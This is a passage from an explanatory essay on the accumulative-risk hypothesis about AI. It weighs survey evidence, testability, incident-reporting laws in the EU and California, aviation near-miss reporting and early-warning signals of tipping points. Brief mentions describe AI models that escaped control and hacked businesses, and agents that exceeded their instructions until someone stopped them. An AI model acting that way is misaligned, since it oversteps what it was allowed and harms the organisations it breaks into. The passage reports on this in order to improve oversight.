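Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction argument. After adjustment for the many hypotheses tested, that fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not appear in the larger June study. The one clearly significant change was the rise of 0.18, which runs counter to the argument. Every group in the June study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

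These results make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they don't show what years of such headlines would do. A person can also rate both kinds of risk as serious, whereas a parliament has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments leave open how talk of catastrophe affects political agendas, research funding and regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

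Kasirzadeh argues that her hypothesis can reconcile the two sides because it treats present harms as possible causes of a catastrophe. Both sides would want better records of how AI affects courts, hospitals and labour markets. They would still disagree about harms that matter greatly to the victims but hardly affect a society's capacity, such as a fake nude photograph of a schoolgirl.

### Is accumulation too complex to track?

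Another objection is that the accumulative hypothesis is of little practical use because nobody could track the combined effects of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the hypothesis's complexity is an advantage, because people who accept that harms in different areas affect one another can design monitoring to look for those connections, critical thresholds and early signs of instability. She suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. She also proposes testing the hypothesis with computer simulations.

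This is a good answer to the charge that the hypothesis is useless, because even a vague worry can help a regulator decide where to look, but it is weaker against the charge that the hypothesis can't be tested. Weather is complex too, but forecasters can check their predictions every day, whereas there is no series of AI-driven collapses to check predictions against. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that modellers still have to validate their models against historical data, and that which early signs to look for remains an open question.

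The hypothesis allows for temporary recoveries and sets no threshold, so it would fit a bad decade as well as a good one, after which someone could still warn that the damage was building up. By Bayes' rule, an observation raises confidence in a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes that observation more likely than its rivals do.

Supporters could fix this by committing to predictions in advance. They might predict that by 2030, hospitals that rely on AI will take at least 20 per cent longer to recover from computer failures than similar hospitals that don't. If the hospitals that rely on AI recovered faster, supporters would have to accept that as evidence against their view.

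### Records that would test the claim

Three kinds of record could produce more distinctive evidence than the existing catalogues:

| Record | Result that would support accumulation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents and near misses | Known failures keep recurring and spread to more organisations | Repeats become rarer and failures stay contained |
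| Long-term studies of users and institutions | Skills or judgment keep declining as use continues | The effects fade, or people adapt |
| Recovery times of essential services | Recovery slows as dependence on AI grows | Recovery stays as fast or speeds up |

Compulsory reporting has begun, but most laws cover only part of what a test would need. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. Reports on these uses could reveal slow harms that journalists miss.

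Few of those reports are likely to arrive soon. A regulation adopted in 2026 postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many serious harms. For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible" to count, so a blackout that engineers repaired within a day might not qualify.

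The rules for general-purpose models are already in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where the EU was affected, and what they have changed in response. The request suggests that the Commission did not yet have a full count.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The reports are confidential, but the office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

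Under California's first AI safety law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company could lose control of a model that broke into several businesses and have nothing to report under that heading. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, calls the narrower coverage a mistake.

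AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on frontier models that include incident reporting. In November 2026, California announced its next steps towards compulsory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues examined the California and New York laws, which apply to only a handful of developers and to the most extreme harms. These laws would provide some evidence about triggers of collapse but almost none about slow weakening.

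Aviation shows how to collect near misses as well. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their landing instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, which normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes. A similar system for AI could collect cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and someone stopped it in time. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, so the system's totals would measure danger no better than the catalogues' totals do.

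Incident reports will miss harms that don't arise from a distinct incident. Li and colleagues recommend studying these harms by following people and organisations over time. Researchers would have to choose in advance which outcomes count as harmful, how long to track them and what to compare them with. A user who grows more confident, for instance, may have been misled or may have learned something. Averages can hide a group that is doing badly, but searching through many groups for a bad result will often turn one up by chance.

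The same approach could work for institutions. A bank might have staff assess a random sample of loan applications without AI each year, and a hospital might do the same with scans. If their unaided work kept getting worse over ten years, while unaided work at places that adopted AI late held steady, that would be good evidence of a growing weakness. Most organisations don't collect such data, and the best time to start is before they depend on AI.

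Electricity companies already keep one of the most useful records, the average time they take to restore a customer's power. American companies report this figure both with and without major storms, which makes it easier to see whether the companies are getting slower. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices could publish similar figures for computer failures, and report how much they rely on AI and whether they have a backup.

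### Slower recovery as an early warning

Recovery times could also give early warning, as the study of Pueblo societies suggests. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argue that many kinds of system recover more slowly as they near a tipping point, beyond which they change abruptly. A healthy lake soon clears after a storm stirs up its mud, but one close to turning permanently murky takes much longer.

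A simple model shows how this works. Let *a* be the share of a disturbance that remains after a week, and suppose that small random shocks keep arriving. As *a* rises towards 1, the system recovers more slowly and its fluctuations grow:

| Share left after a week (*a*) | Time for half the disturbance to fade | Size of fluctuations (variance, relative to one week's shocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 1.3 |
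| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 50 |

The last column is 1 / (1 − *a*²). An observer could therefore watch for larger swings, or for weeks that increasingly resemble the week before, without knowing exactly what is wrong. This approach would suit the accumulation argument because nobody knows which combination of harms might be dangerous.

The signals have sometimes worked. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to a lake in Michigan until its food web changed. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers knew what they were about to cause, and they had a similar lake nearby for comparison.

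The signals have performed poorly elsewhere. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), and found that most predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) studied American stock-market crashes and found no consistent slowing of recovery beforehand, though prices did become more variable. Some abrupt changes don't involve a gradual approach to a tipping point. A large enough cyberattack could cause a blackout in a grid that had been recovering well from small faults.

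Studying only known collapses can also make early warning signals seem more reliable than they are. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) by simulating systems that were not approaching a tipping point. Some collapsed by chance, and many of those showed what looked like a warning, because a run of random shocks had pushed them steadily in one direction. A fair test of the signals therefore has to include systems that did not collapse.

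Even a fairly accurate signal would produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 societies tested are near a tipping point, and the signal detects 80 per cent of them but also appears in 10 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag 8 societies and wrongly flag 99, so about one alarm in 13 would be real.

Whether that is good enough depends on how people respond to the warning. Shutting down a country's AI systems because of a warning that is usually wrong would be very disruptive, and people would start ignoring it after a few false alarms. A hospital could instead practise working without its AI for a day. It would lose little if the warning was false, and it would learn how well its staff could manage.
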